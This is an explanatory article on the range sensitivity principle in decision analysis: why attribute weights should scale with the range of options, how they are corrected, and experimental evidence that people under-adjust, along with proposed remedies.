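# The range sensitivity principle: why the weight of a criterion should depend on how much the options differ on it

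## What the principle says and why it follows from adding weighted scores

The range sensitivity principle is a rule in decision analysis, the study of how to make complicated choices systematically. It applies when options differ on several attributes, or criteria, such as the price and safety of a car. A common way to compare such options is to score each one on every attribute, multiply each score by the attribute's weight and add up the results. Under the principle, an attribute's weight has to depend on its range, the gap between the worst and the best level on the scale in use. Von Nitzsch and Weber write in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), "The greater the range, the greater the weight has to be."

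Suppose a person shopping for a washing machine thinks that cost matters more than quality. In one shop, the machines cost between $600 and $620 and last between 4 and 12 years. Twenty dollars is trivial compared with eight more years of use, so quality should settle the choice. In another shop, prices run from $300 to $1,500 and every machine lasts 9 or 10 years, so cost should settle it. The shopper's tastes are the same in both shops, so nobody can turn "cost matters more than quality" into a weight without knowing how much the machines differ in cost and in quality. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, notes that people readily say health is more important than money while paying little attention to how much health or how much money is involved.

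### The additive value model

The usual rule for combining scores is the additive value model, which Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe as the most commonly used model in the field:

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an option and xᵢ is its level on attribute i. The value function vᵢ converts that level into a score from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. A level scores 0.5 if its value is halfway between those of the worst and best levels. The weights wᵢ add up to 1.

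Adding weighted scores is legitimate only under certain conditions. The main one is preferential independence, which Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, explains as the requirement that trade-offs between two attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. This requirement was not met in one case where Ralph Keeney helped the engineering consultancy Woodward-Clyde write down its objectives. The planners considered treating pay rises for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for associate candidates as separate attributes. But for reasons of equity, the amount of retained earnings worth giving up for the candidates' rises depended on how large a rise the other groups were getting, so the planners kept a single attribute for base pay.

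When the model holds, it determines what a weight means. An option at the worst level on every attribute scores 0 on each, so its total is 0. Raising only attribute i to its best level raises that attribute's score to 1 and the total to wᵢ. The weight wᵢ is therefore the value of moving attribute i from worst to best, as a share of the value of moving every attribute from worst to best. Changing either end point of an attribute's range changes what its weight measures.

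### Correcting a weight for a new range

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, worked out the exact correction before testing whether students could make it. Suppose the range of attribute 1 changes. Write v₁ for the old value function and v₁′ for the new one, which again runs from 0 to 1 but between different levels. Both describe the same preferences, so for any two levels x₁ and y₁ the differences must be proportional:

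v₁(x₁) − v₁(y₁) = T₁ [v₁′(x₁) − v₁′(y₁)]

To find T₁, let x₁ and y₁ be the best and worst levels of the new range. The bracket then equals 1, and T₁ is the share of the old value scale that the new range covers. If the new range takes in only half of the old scale, T₁ is 0.5. If the range widens, the new ends lie beyond the old ones and T₁ is above 1. Multiplying both sides by the old weight gives

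w₁ [v₁(x₁) − v₁(y₁)] = (T₁w₁) [v₁′(x₁) − v₁′(y₁)]

The left side is what a move from y₁ to x₁ used to add to an option's total. On the new scale the same move adds the same amount only if the weight is T₁w₁. (Moving the zero point also shifts every option's total by the same constant, which leaves the ranking alone.) The last step is to make the weights sum to 1 again. When several ranges change at once,

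new wᵢ = Tᵢwᵢ / (T₁w₁ + T₂w₂ + … + Tₙwₙ)

with T equal to 1 for every attribute whose range stayed as it was. If the value functions are straight lines, T is simply the new range divided by the old one. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt mention a practical use of the formula from 1977, in an evaluation of nuclear waste disposal sites. The experts had set their weights with ranges in mind that were often much wider than those of the actual sites, and the analysts, Harry Otway and Ward Edwards, recalculated the weights instead of asking for new ones.

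Weights need correcting when the scales are local, meaning that their ends are the worst and best levels among the options at hand. Fischer (1995) states the principle for this case in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. The ends of a global scale don't change when options are added or removed, so the weights can stay fixed.

The 1978 report illustrates the rule with apartments. A certain tenant values a drop in rent from $300 to $280 as much as a drop in the distance to work from 15 miles to 5. On scales from 0 to 100, the rent cut adds 10 points and the shorter distance adds 50. Since the tenant values the two changes equally, the weight of rent must be five times the weight of distance. If 15 and 5 miles are instead the worst and best distances on offer, the same ten-mile difference adds 100 points, so the weight of rent must be ten times the weight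 of distance, even though the tenant's preferences haven't changed.

With only these two attributes, the weights and their ratio come out as follows.

| Ranges | Rent to distance | Weight of rent | Weight of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 to 1 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Distance range halved | 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Rent range halved | 2.5 to 1 | 0.714 | 0.286 |

The ratios change in proportion to T, but the normalised weights do not. Halving the distance range cuts the weight of distance by 45 percent, while halving the rent range cuts the weight of rent by only 14 percent. This is because shrinking one weight also shrinks the sum by which it is divided, which partly offsets the reduction. The offset is largest for an attribute that already held most of the total weight. A small change in a normalised weight can therefore be the full correction, so anyone checking whether people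 adjust properly has to compare their weights with those the formula gives or look at ratios.

### Why the weight must move when the trade-off must not

Psychologists often require that the trade-offs they measure not depend on the range of the options, which sounds like the opposite of the range sensitivity principle. Suppose that going from 50 to 100 minutes matters exactly as much to someone as going from $20 to $40. Baron argues that the two changes should matter equally whether the amounts of money under consideration run from $20 to $40 or from $2 to $400, because utility is a matter of achieving goals, and how far a person achieves them depends on what happens, not on what other options were available.

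Weights must change with the range because the range should not affect the rate of substitution, which is how much of one attribute a person would give up for one unit of another. With straight-line value functions and ranges R₁ and R₂, one unit of attribute 1 adds w₁/R₁ to the total and one unit of attribute 2 adds w₂/R₂, so the rate of substitution is (w₁/R₁)/(w₂/R₂). If R₁ doubles while the ratio of the weights stays the same, the rate halves. To keep the rate the same, w₁ has to double relative to w₂.

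The apartment example shows what goes wrong when the weights don't change with the ranges. If value is linear in both rent and distance, the tenant's weights of five to one, over ranges of $200 and 20 miles, make a mile worth $2. Suppose the most distant apartments drop off the list, shrinking the distance range to 10 miles, and the tenant keeps the same weights. The full $200 now counts five times as much as the full 10 miles, which makes a mile worth $4. Suppose also that one of the remaining apartments is $30 cheaper than another but 10 miles farther from work. At the tenant's true rate of $2 a mile, the extra distance counts as $20, so the cheaper apartment scores higher. With the unadjusted weights it counts as $40, so the cheaper apartment scores lower, even though neither apartment has changed.

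### The scaling constant

Keeney and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa built this reading of weights into the theory of choice with several objectives. Their book first circulated as a manuscript, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975). In the 1976 published version, which Parnell and Trainor quote, the decision maker imagines an option that is worst on every attribute and chooses which attributes to raise to their best levels. "Scaling constant", written kᵢ, is a better name for such a weight than "importance". If the utility of the all-worst option is 0 and that of the all-best option is 1, then kᵢ is the utility of an option that is best on attribute i and worst on all the rest.

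This holds beyond the additive model. Keeney gives conditions under which a utility function must be either additive, in which case the constants sum to 1, or multiplicative, in which case they do not. When one attribute is at its best level and all the others are at their worst, both formulas reduce to that attribute's constant. The constant therefore depends on the end points in both cases, though the simple reweighting formula above applies only to the additive one.

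Woodward-Clyde changed from one idea of a weight to the other. In 1972 its planning committee had spread weights over twelve attributes. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) lists four shortcomings of that exercise, the first being that the committee had set the weights without explicitly considering the ranges. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the firm's affiliates, then started again with a revised list of ten attributes. Nair compared options that had one attribute at its best and the rest at their worst, and he preferred the one with retained earnings at the top of their range, 8 percent of fees. Retained earnings therefore had the largest constant. To measure it, Keeney offered Nair a choice between that option and a lottery that would put all ten attributes at their best with some probability and all at their worst otherwise.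 Nair was indifferent when the probability was 0.67, so the constant was 0.67. Because the ten constants summed to 4.505, not 1, the firm's utility function was multiplicative.

The committee's error was insufficient sensitivity to range, which Keeney later called "the most common critical mistake" in a 1992 book, as Baron reports.

### Ranges of value and ranges that carry information

T is a share of the value scale, so a share of the range in dollars or miles is a safe substitute only when value is linear in those units. Nair's value for retained earnings was not linear. He was indifferent between 2 percent for certain and an even chance of 0 or 8 percent, which puts 2 percent at 0.5 on his utility scale, and his other answers put 4 percent at 0.75. In an additive model with that curve, cutting the range to 0–4 percent would leave T at 0.75, while cutting it to 4–8 percent would leave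 T at 0.25, even though each is half of the original range.

The planners at the same firm measured formal training as degrees per professional, counting a bachelor's degree as one, a master's as two and a doctorate as three. Nair thought an average of 2.1 was best and considered 1.5 and 2.5 about equally bad. Lowering the top of the range from 2.5 to 2.1 would shorten the range by two-fifths, yet the best level would still be 2.1 and the worst level would be no better than before, so the weight should not change.

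In some cases, the range should change what a unit is worth. Baron gives the example of an exam graded on a curve, where ten more marks lift a student past fewer classmates when the marks are widely spread. If the spread doubles and each mark is worth half as much, moving from the bottom of the class to the top is worth the same as before, so leaving the weight unchanged is correct. Emotions can have a similar effect. For example, winning $80 may feel better as the first prize than when somebody else has won $160. A buyer who doesn't know what "total harmonic distortion" means on an audio system may also treat the range on display as a clue to what counts as a large difference, which is reasonable without better information. These exceptions matter for experiments because an unchanged weight is clear evidence of error only when a unit's worth doesn't depend on the range, as with rent.

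### How analysts ask for weights

Fischer distinguishes three methods: direct importance weights, swing weights and trade-off weights. With the direct method, the analyst asks how important each attribute is. In Edwards's SMART procedure (the Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique), the person gives 10 points to the least important attribute and rates the others as multiples of it. For example, a car buyer who considers interior noise least important might be asked how many times as important trunk size is. If the answer is five, trunk size gets 50 points. The buyer can answer without considering the ranges, even when they are shown. Parnell and Trainor call this an inadequately defined question. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt point out that "importance" ordinarily suggests something that stays the same across situations, as when people say that money is always the most important consideration.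 Edwards himself later agreed with the criticism, writing in a 1994 paper with Hutton Barron that SMART's neglect of ranges made it "not intellectually acceptable."

To set swing weights, the analyst asks the person to compare the change from worst to best on one criterion with the change from worst to best on another. In Fischer's study of job offers, as Baron describes it, respondents judged how large the difference between 5 and 25 vacation days was as a fraction of the difference between starting salaries of $25,000 and $35,000. An answer of one-fifth makes the weight of vacation one-fifth of the weight of salary. If the vacation range shrinks to 10–20 days and every day is worth the same, the answer should fall to one-tenth.

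A trade-off weight comes from two changes that the person judges equally valuable. Keeney described an option with the retirement plan at its best and retained earnings at zero, and asked Nair how high retained earnings would have to be to match it if the retirement plan were at its worst. Nair answered 3 percent of fees. On his utility curve 3 percent scores 0.66, so the weight of the retirement plan had to be 0.66 times the weight of retained earnings. Nair never had to say how important either criterion was. But the result depends on the curve. An analyst who had assumed a straight line from 0 to 8 percent would have scored 3 percent at 0.375, and the retirement plan's weight relative to retained earnings would have been little more than half as large.

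## Experiments that changed the range and watched the weights

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people correct their weights when the range changes. They taught 24 psychology undergraduates at the University of Southern California to use SMART, Edwards's method of rating each attribute's importance as a multiple of the least important one. They told the students to take ranges into account and explained that if one attribute has a weight of 50 and another 10, losing a tenth of the value scale on the first is five times as bad as losing a tenth on the second.

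Each student weighted six attributes in two problems, choosing an apartment and a site for a liquefied natural gas plant. The students then did both problems again with one range changed. Break-ins near the apartments ranged from 0 to 20 a year in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. Environmental damage from the plant ranged up to $16 million in one version and up to $12 million in the other. Half the students saw the ranges grow and half saw them shrink.

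Four students couldn't follow the instructions, so the researchers had 40 revised weights from the other 20. Nineteen weights moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and five stayed the same. Most of those that moved in the right direction didn't move far enough, and only one of the 40 was correct. But the correct change was usually only 5 to 15 percent of the original weight, so random variation between a student's two attempts could easily have hidden it. The errors changed which option came out best in only 3 of the 40 cases.

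In the second, much simpler experiment, the researchers showed 69 students three cars that differed only in gas mileage and weight. They said that mileage, which ran from 10 to 30 miles per gallon, was twice as important to the experimenter as the car's weight. Then they asked what the importance weights should be if a discovery doubled every car's mileage, to a range of 20 to 60. The ratio of the importance weights should have gone from 2:1 to 4:1. In a first group of 34 students, 24 said that nothing should change and five gave exactly the right answer. The other students read a longer explanation, which said that the weights had to change and asked in which direction. It seems to have confused them. Thirteen gave weights that didn't add up to 1, and of the 21 who gave usable answers, 14 moved the weights the wrong way.

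Those 14 may have been reasoning sensibly about fuel. Over 12,000 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 800 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 400. Someone who cares about fuel would therefore lower the weight of mileage. But the students were supposed to use the experimenter's values, which rule this out. Under those values, going from 20 to 30 was worth half of the old range, and going from 20 to 40 was worth half of the new one. Since 40 is better than 30, the new range had to be worth more than the old. The exact answer of 4:1 also requires value to rise linearly with miles per gallon.

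Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested that people have a plausible set of options in mind when they judge importance. This would explain how people can rank attributes before seeing any options, and why a small change in the options has so little effect on their weights. The researchers proposed dropping the word "importance" and asking people how much they would like to move from the worst level to the best.

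### The range sensitivity index

Von Nitzsch and Weber devised the range sensitivity index (RSI) to measure how much of the required correction people make. It uses the odds of a weight, w/(1 − w), which is the ratio of one attribute's weight to the combined weight of all the others. In the form given by Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, it amounts to

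RSI = (observed odds − old odds) / (required odds − old odds)

Odds avoid the distortion caused by making weights sum to 1. When only one range changes, the reweighting formula turns w into Tw/(Tw + 1 − w), so the new odds are T times the old odds.

In the car problem, mileage starts with a weight of 0.667, or odds of 2, and should end with a weight of 0.8, or odds of 4. If a student answers 0.75, the odds are 3, so the RSI is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. An RSI of 1 means full adjustment, 0 means none, and a negative number means the weight moved in the wrong direction.

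Von Nitzsch and Weber tested two ways of obtaining weights. In the direct ratio method, people say how many times as important one attribute is as another. In the regression procedure, people evaluate the options and the analyst finds the weights that best reproduce those evaluations. People adjusted too little with both methods, but the regression weights came closer to what the theory requires. According to Monat, the RSI ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34, so people made about a third of the required adjustment on average. For a 2005 marketing study by Gedenk and Sattler, Monat lists RSI values from 0.07 to 0.73 and the same average.

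Von Nitzsch and Weber also examined weights based on an "intuitive range" and found them no better than weights for a range the experimenter had picked. They should have been better if people judge importance with some natural range in mind. The result is evidence against the idea that importance judgments are sound as long as the analyst can find the range that goes with them.

### Changing the question

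Fischer ran two experiments comparing direct importance weights, swing weights and trade-off weights. In the job-offer task, vacation ranged either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25 days, so it should have had twice the weight relative to salary when the range was wider. Baron reports that doubling the range made almost no difference to direct importance weights. Swing weights and trade-off weights did increase with the range, but less than they should have.

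To see what the RSIs mean in money, suppose a person gives the 10-day vacation range a tenth of the weight of the $10,000 salary range. If value is linear, each vacation day is worth $100. If the vacation range doubles to 20 days, its weight should rise to a fifth of the salary weight, so that a day is still worth $100. The table applies the RSIs that Monat reports for Fischer's methods to this example.

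| Method | RSI | Value of a day over the wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance weights | 0.12 | $56 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 | $81 |
| Trade-off weights | 0.63–0.78 | $82–$89 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | $100 |

The assumption of linear value matters less here than in the car problem because both vacation ranges are centred on 15 days. Extra days may be worth less to people who already have many, but the wider range adds five days at each end, so the higher value of the days added at the bottom partly offsets the lower value of those added at the top. For example, if value followed the square root of the number of days, the wider range would be worth 2.11 times as much as the narrower one instead of twice as much. People would then have fallen slightly further short than the RSIs suggest.

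Fischer explained the differences with the value comparison hypothesis. It holds that weights are more sensitive to ranges when the task makes people compare values, or differences in value, across attributes. Swing and trade-off questions require such comparisons, but questions about importance don't.

Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found further support for the hypothesis. Lin tested the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that derives weights from judgments of how much more important one criterion is than another. These weights and direct ratio weights were both significantly less range-sensitive than swing weights or trade-off weights, even though users of the analytic hierarchy process worked from the bottom up, judging the options on each criterion before weighting the criteria. Apparently, the chance to notice how much the options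 differ does not replace comparing those differences directly across criteria.

Swing questions don't always work well, though. Monat cites an unpublished 1984 study by Stewart and Ely in which people gave swing weights to the results of pollution control, and the weights depended only weakly on the range. Stewart and Ely suspected that the weights expressed general attitudes towards the criteria rather than specific trade-offs.

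Trade-off weights had another problem in Fischer's experiments, because they gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. The RSI can't detect this kind of error because it measures how a weight changes, not whether it was right to begin with. If someone always overstates the ratio of salary's weight to vacation's by half but adjusts it fully when the range changes, the RSI is still 1, a perfect score.

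### Inferring weights from ratings of whole options

Researchers can also infer trade-offs without asking about weights. They have people rate many options, such as apartments with different rents and commutes, and calculate from the ratings how large a change in one attribute makes up for a given change in another.

These studies measure the rate of substitution, not the weight, so a finding that range has no effect is what the principle predicts. Suppose the ratings show that a person would pay $50 more in rent to save 10 minutes of commuting, whatever the other commutes on the list. The full range is then worth $80 if commutes run from 10 to 26 minutes and $245 if they run from 1 to 50, so the weight of commuting roughly triples, as the principle requires.

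Monat misses this distinction when counting a 1991 study by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron as a violation of the principle. The range had no effect in five of their six experiments, but as Baron explains, the two were studying rates of substitution. The exception used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skills that people couldn't relate to anything they knew. Beattie and Baron thought it reasonable to use the range as a guide in that case.

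Barbara Mellers and Alan Cooke did find range effects in 1994 with familiar attributes, such as an apartment's distance from campus. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* describes an experiment of this kind in which people rated apartments by rent and commuting time. The difference between a 10-minute and a 26-minute commute affected the ratings less when commutes ran from 1 to 50 minutes than when they ran from 10 to 26. This may be because people judge a difference by how much of the range it covers. Those 16 minutes cover all of the narrow range but only about a third of the wide one.

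The effect can be large enough to reverse a preference. In studies reported in *The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement*, people evaluated apartments by rent and distance to campus. Some saw a narrow range of rents and a wide range of distances, while others saw the opposite. The two groups ranked the same pair of apartments in opposite orders.

### The size of the numbers

Baron suspected that some range effects come from the size of the numbers, because experimenters who widen a range usually raise its top as well. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown in 1981 that most people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but few would do so for $5 off a $125 jacket. The $5 is worth the same in both cases, but people seem to judge it as a share of the price.

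To separate the effect of range from the effect of overall price size, Baron had 53 people, most of them students, rate offers for CD players and television sets that differed in price and travel time. Tripling the prices changed the inferred value of an hour more than fourfold, with estimates of $20.32 and $89.33. Changing the ranges while keeping the overall size of the prices the same made little difference, with estimates of $43.60 and $46.13. Price size also affected what people said they would pay to save an hour of travel, which was $15.68 when buying a $90 CD player and $29.44 when buying a $270 television.

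A second experiment gave the opposite result. Each screen showed four purchases. The first two set the ranges, and the last two were the same in both conditions. When the price range was narrow, people rated the cheaper of the last two purchases higher, by 0.30 points on a nine-point scale. When the price range was wide, they rated the one with less travel higher, by 0.34 points. Adding $100 to every price made no significant difference. Baron tentatively suggests that people judge differences relative to zero unless the task draws their attention to both ends of the range. The range effect disappeared when people compared two purchases directly instead of rating each one, but Baron still concluded that ratings of whole options are not a reliable way to measure trade-offs.

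### Attributes that are hard to judge

How well people understand an attribute also matters. Yeung and Soman (2005), in *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect*, asked 120 undergraduates to choose between two handheld computers, one costing $441 and a better one costing $543. Four other models made the ranges of both price and quality either narrow or wide. All the students saw price as a complicated instalment plan and quality as screen size and memory. The researchers made price easier to judge for some students by adding a single effective price, and made quality easier to judge by adding an overall rating.

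The table shows the average preference on a scale from 1, for definitely the cheaper computer, to 9, for definitely the more expensive one.

| Easy to judge | Narrow ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Price and quality | 6.00 | 6.13 |
| Neither | 6.20 | 6.13 |
| Price only | 6.27 | 4.53 |
| Quality only | 4.73 | 6.27 |

When only price was easy to judge, widening the ranges made the difference in quality look smaller but left the perceived difference in price about the same, so students moved towards the cheaper computer. When only quality was easy to judge, they moved towards the better one. The researchers expected both differences to look smaller when neither attribute was easy to judge, but the changes weren't statistically significant.

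These results fit Beattie and Baron's finding that people relied on the range when a scale meant nothing to them. They don't explain the apartment studies, since people know what rent and distance mean.

### Relative thinking

Economists have built a similar idea into a model of choice. In Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, a person chooses the option with the highest value of

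w(Δ₁)u₁ + w(Δ₂)u₂ + … + w(Δₙ)uₙ

uᵢ is the utility an option provides on attribute i, and Δᵢ is the highest uᵢ among the options minus the lowest. The multiplier w(Δ) falls as the range widens, so a given difference counts for less. But w(Δ) × Δ rises, so a difference that spans the whole range still counts for more when the range is wider.

The multiplier applies to each unit of utility, so it differs from a weight in decision analysis, which applies to the whole range. Moving an attribute from worst to best adds w(Δ) × Δ, and this product corresponds to the weight. Under the range sensitivity principle, w would be constant and doubling the range would double the product. In the model, doubling the range multiplies the product by between 1 and 2, which gives an RSI between 0 and 1. For example, if w(Δ) is 1/√Δ, the product grows by a factor of 1.41 and the RSI is 0.41. So weights that change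 too little in some studies and trade-offs that change when they shouldn't in others can reflect the same error.

Much of the earlier evidence comes from students making imaginary choices. Bushong and colleagues recruited American adults online, and one of their two experiments involved real work and pay. In the other, people imagined spending half an hour in a shop and finding that the phone they wanted cost $500. They could save $5 by filling out a 15-minute survey. Of those who had expected a price between $490 and $510 and a visit of 5 to 55 minutes, 58 percent said they would do it, compared with 44 percent of those who had expected a price between $190 and $810 and a visit of 15 to 45 minutes.

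In the other experiment, 570 people ranked four combinations of pay and tedious tasks, knowing that their ranking would affect their own work and pay. The researchers compared preferences between two combinations that everyone saw, $2.20 for 14 tasks and $2.80 for 18 tasks. For one group, the other two combinations made the range of tasks wide (2 to 30) and kept the range of pay narrow. For the second group, they made the range of pay wide ($0.50 to $4.50) and kept the range of tasks narrow. The average pay and average number of tasks were the same in both groups. In the first group, 46.3 percent preferred $2.80 for 18 tasks, compared with 35.5 percent in the second.

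The focusing model that Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl published in 2013 predicts the opposite. In their model, a wide range attracts attention and makes each unit count for more, which would mean an RSI above 1. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested the two theories in a laboratory by varying the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. People bought more when a price increase widened the range of prices, as relative thinking predicts. Somerville estimated that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17 percent more.

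Focusing could still matter more when there are many attributes. Bushong and colleagues suggest that people may then overlook attributes with narrow ranges and concentrate on those with wide ones. Their experiments involved only two attributes at a time, fewer than most decision analyses include.

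## Whether the error changes decisions, and which remedies work

Adjusting weights too little when ranges change often does no harm. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's experiment, the errors changed which option came out best in only 3 of 40 cases, but no range changed by more than a third. Monat constructed an example in which a range changes much more and the error leads to choosing the wrong car.

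### When a wrong weight picks the wrong option

A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and three other attributes 0.1 each.

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 7 | 5 | 4 |

On local scales from 0 to 10, the Cavalier scores 10 for price and 0 for everything else, for a total of 7. The Accord scores 0 for price and 10 for everything else, for a total of 3. The Saturn's total is 4.1. The Cavalier therefore ranks first under the unadjusted weights, though its only advantage is that it saves the buyer $200.

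Monat assumes that the buyer had a price range of $8,000 in mind when choosing the weight of 0.7. The actual range is a fortieth of that. Correcting all four weights for the actual ranges lowers the weight of price to about 0.18, and the Accord beats the Cavalier by 8.2 to 1.8.

If w is the weight of price, the Accord scores 10(1 − w) and the Cavalier scores 10w, so the choice changes at w = 0.5. The odds of the weight, w/(1 − w), start at 2.33 and should fall to 0.22, but the cars tie once the odds fall to 1. That takes an RSI of (1 − 2.33)/(0.22 − 2.33) = 0.63. Swing weights reached 0.62 in Fischer's experiments, which would be just short of this, while trade-off weights, at 0.63 to 0.78, would be just good enough.

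The RSI needed depends on price's initial weight. The table uses the same cars and ranges and divides the remaining weight equally among the other attributes.

| Importance weight of price | RSI needed to pick the Accord |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 |

A buyer who gives price less than half the weight picks the Accord even without adjustment. The error is dangerous when the options barely differ on a heavily weighted attribute and the option slightly better on it is worse on the others.

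### Keeping importance weights and fixing the scale

Monat's remedy keeps people's importance weights but replaces local scales with global ones. The buyer names a price that would score 10, say $12,000, and one that would score 0, say $20,000, even if no car on the list has either price. The three cars then score between 4.9 and 5.1 for price. If the other attributes also get global scales and the weights stay the same, the Accord scores 5.5 overall, the Saturn 5.0 and the Cavalier 4.9.

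The argument for this remedy is that it suits the way people think. They regard importance as part of their values, so lowering a weight because the options are similar feels like giving up a value. If every design for a bridge far exceeds the safety standard, an analyst using local scales may give safety almost no weight. Monat objects that safety is still vitally important to the decision maker, and that only the small differences are unimportant.

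Monat also suspects that people have ranges in mind when they talk about importance, as Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested. Someone who says that saving lives is ten times as important as saving money would probably say they hadn't meant trillions of dollars. When Monat asked 42 people to rate the food at two restaurants from 0 to 10, 88 percent said they had compared it with food at other restaurants they knew. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that "intuitive" ranges didn't improve weights, which counts against this idea, but Monat replies that they never asked people for the ends of their global scales.

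To test the remedy, Monat asked 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute to evaluate three cars like those above, priced from $22,900 to $23,100. The participants named very good and very poor prices and mileages, then gave importance weights without considering the three cars. They also gave swing weights for the cars' actual ranges. Monat later repeated the experiment with televisions and electric guitars. The table shows how many participants gave weights that produced the rankings Monat considered correct.

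| Expected ranking | Global scales and importance weights | Local scales and swing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accord first | 100% | 98% |
| Saturn above Cavalier | 100% | 86% |
| Panasonic television first | 100% | 100% |
| Sony above Hitachi | 100% | 77% |
| Rickenbacker guitar first | 100% | 100% |
| Fender above Gibson | 98% | 95% |

Swing weights almost always picked the expected winner. The differences were mainly in the order of the other two options, with 14 percent of people ranking the Cavalier above the Saturn. The reason seems to be that people adjusted their weights too little for the narrow price range. Among people whose two car rankings disagreed, the median importance weight of price was 0.36 and the median swing weight was 0.33, although the actual price range was only a fiftieth of their median global range. Among people whose rankings agreed, the median swing weight was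 0.11. Two-thirds of the people in the car experiment preferred the importance questions.

These results support global scales less strongly than they seem to, because Monat decided which rankings were correct. The Saturn cost $100 more than the Cavalier and offered one more mile per gallon, one more point for style and the same performance. Someone who would rather keep the $100 isn't making a mistake by preferring the Cavalier.

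Monat also chose problems that would expose the weakness of local scales, and with global scales almost any weights would have passed the test. On a typical participant's global scales, the Cavalier led the Saturn by 0.08 points on price but trailed by 0.56 on mileage and by 1 on style. If the other attributes shared the remaining weight equally, price would have needed a weight above 0.87 to put the Cavalier ahead. So the perfect score doesn't show that the importance weights were accurate.

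A more basic problem is that a global scale satisfies the range sensitivity principle only if the importance weight refers to the range of that scale. The worst prices people named ran from $22,000 to $60,000, and nobody asked them to weight price with their own best and worst prices in mind. Suppose someone gives price a weight of 0.36 and mileage 0.20, with mileage running from 18 to 36 miles per gallon. If the price scale runs from $18,000 to $31,000, an extra mile per gallon is worth about $400. If the same person had named $60,000 as the worst price and kept the same weights, an extra mile per gallon would be worth about $1,300.

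The first example has the same weakness. If the buyer had been thinking of a price range of $1,500 instead of $8,000, full adjustment would leave price with a weight of 0.54, and the Cavalier would be the right choice.

A better version of the remedy would keep the global scale and ask a swing question about its two ends. The score would locate an option on the scale, and the weight would represent what the full length of the scale is worth, so the two wouldn't duplicate each other. Monat doubts that this combination is wise because it seems to count the range twice, but cites three groups of analysts who had already used it. People would still have to judge the swings correctly, and Monat's experiments didn't include the combination.

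### Asking for two changes of equal value

Trade-off questions usually fix one of the two changes in advance. In 1996, Jonathan Baron and J. Greene left both open. They asked people for an amount of extra tax and a percentage cut in land purchases for national parks that would be equally bad, rather than asking how much extra tax they would pay to prevent a 10 percent cut. Baron reports that leaving both open made people more sensitive to quantity than fixing one.

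*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes a study in which people would pay only 20 percent more for a car safety device that prevented three times as many injuries. Respondents who must name both amounts have to think about quantity.

The two amounts determine the weights once the analyst has the value functions. Suppose someone considers $30 in tax as bad as a 2 percent cut in land purchases. If value is linear and the ranges are $300 and 10 percent, then $30 is a tenth of the tax range and 2 percent is a fifth of the land range, so the tax range must have twice the weight of the land range. The smaller the two changes are, the more this result depends on having the right value functions.

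### Showing people their inconsistencies

If someone judges condition A to be half as bad as B, and B half as bad as C, then A must be a quarter as bad as C. People usually give a higher figure because they don't adjust enough for the more severe standard of comparison. Baron tested two ways of helping them resolve such conflicts.

In one experiment, 63 people compared side effects of cancer treatment, such as nausea and fatigue. Some questions halved the probability or duration of the milder side effect, which should have halved the answer. When a person's three answers on a screen conflicted, buttons appeared for raising or lowering each one, and the person had to make them agree before going on. The answer for the halved side effect was 0.526 times the answer for the full one before the corrections and 0.505 times after. People made larger changes when the buttons directed them towards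 greater sensitivity than when they directed them the other way, so the improvement wasn't simply forced. But the initial answers were already close to the correct ratio, perhaps because people saw all three questions together.

In the other experiment, 58 people compared health conditions in groups of three, such as a splint on the finger, hand or arm. They first made each comparison on a separate screen. Later they saw the three comparisons together, sometimes with a set of consistent answers they could ignore. They answered both by judging directly how bad one condition was relative to another and by saying how many days with each would be equally bad (a time trade-off). The table shows how far, on average, the comparison between the mildest and the most severe condition exceeded the product of the other two.

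| | Separate screens | Together | Together, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment | 78% | 20% | 10% |
| Time trade-off | 91% | 29% | 12% |

Most of the improvement appeared on the screens without suggestions. But people were answering for the second time, and Baron showed both kinds of screen in random order, so practice and suggestions on earlier screens may explain some of that improvement.

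Consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who answers 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 can remove the conflict either by lowering the last figure to 0.25 or by raising the first two to 0.63. Baron and colleagues found in 1999 that different ways of measuring the value of health agreed better after people had made each set of answers consistent, which is some evidence that the corrections improve the judgments themselves.

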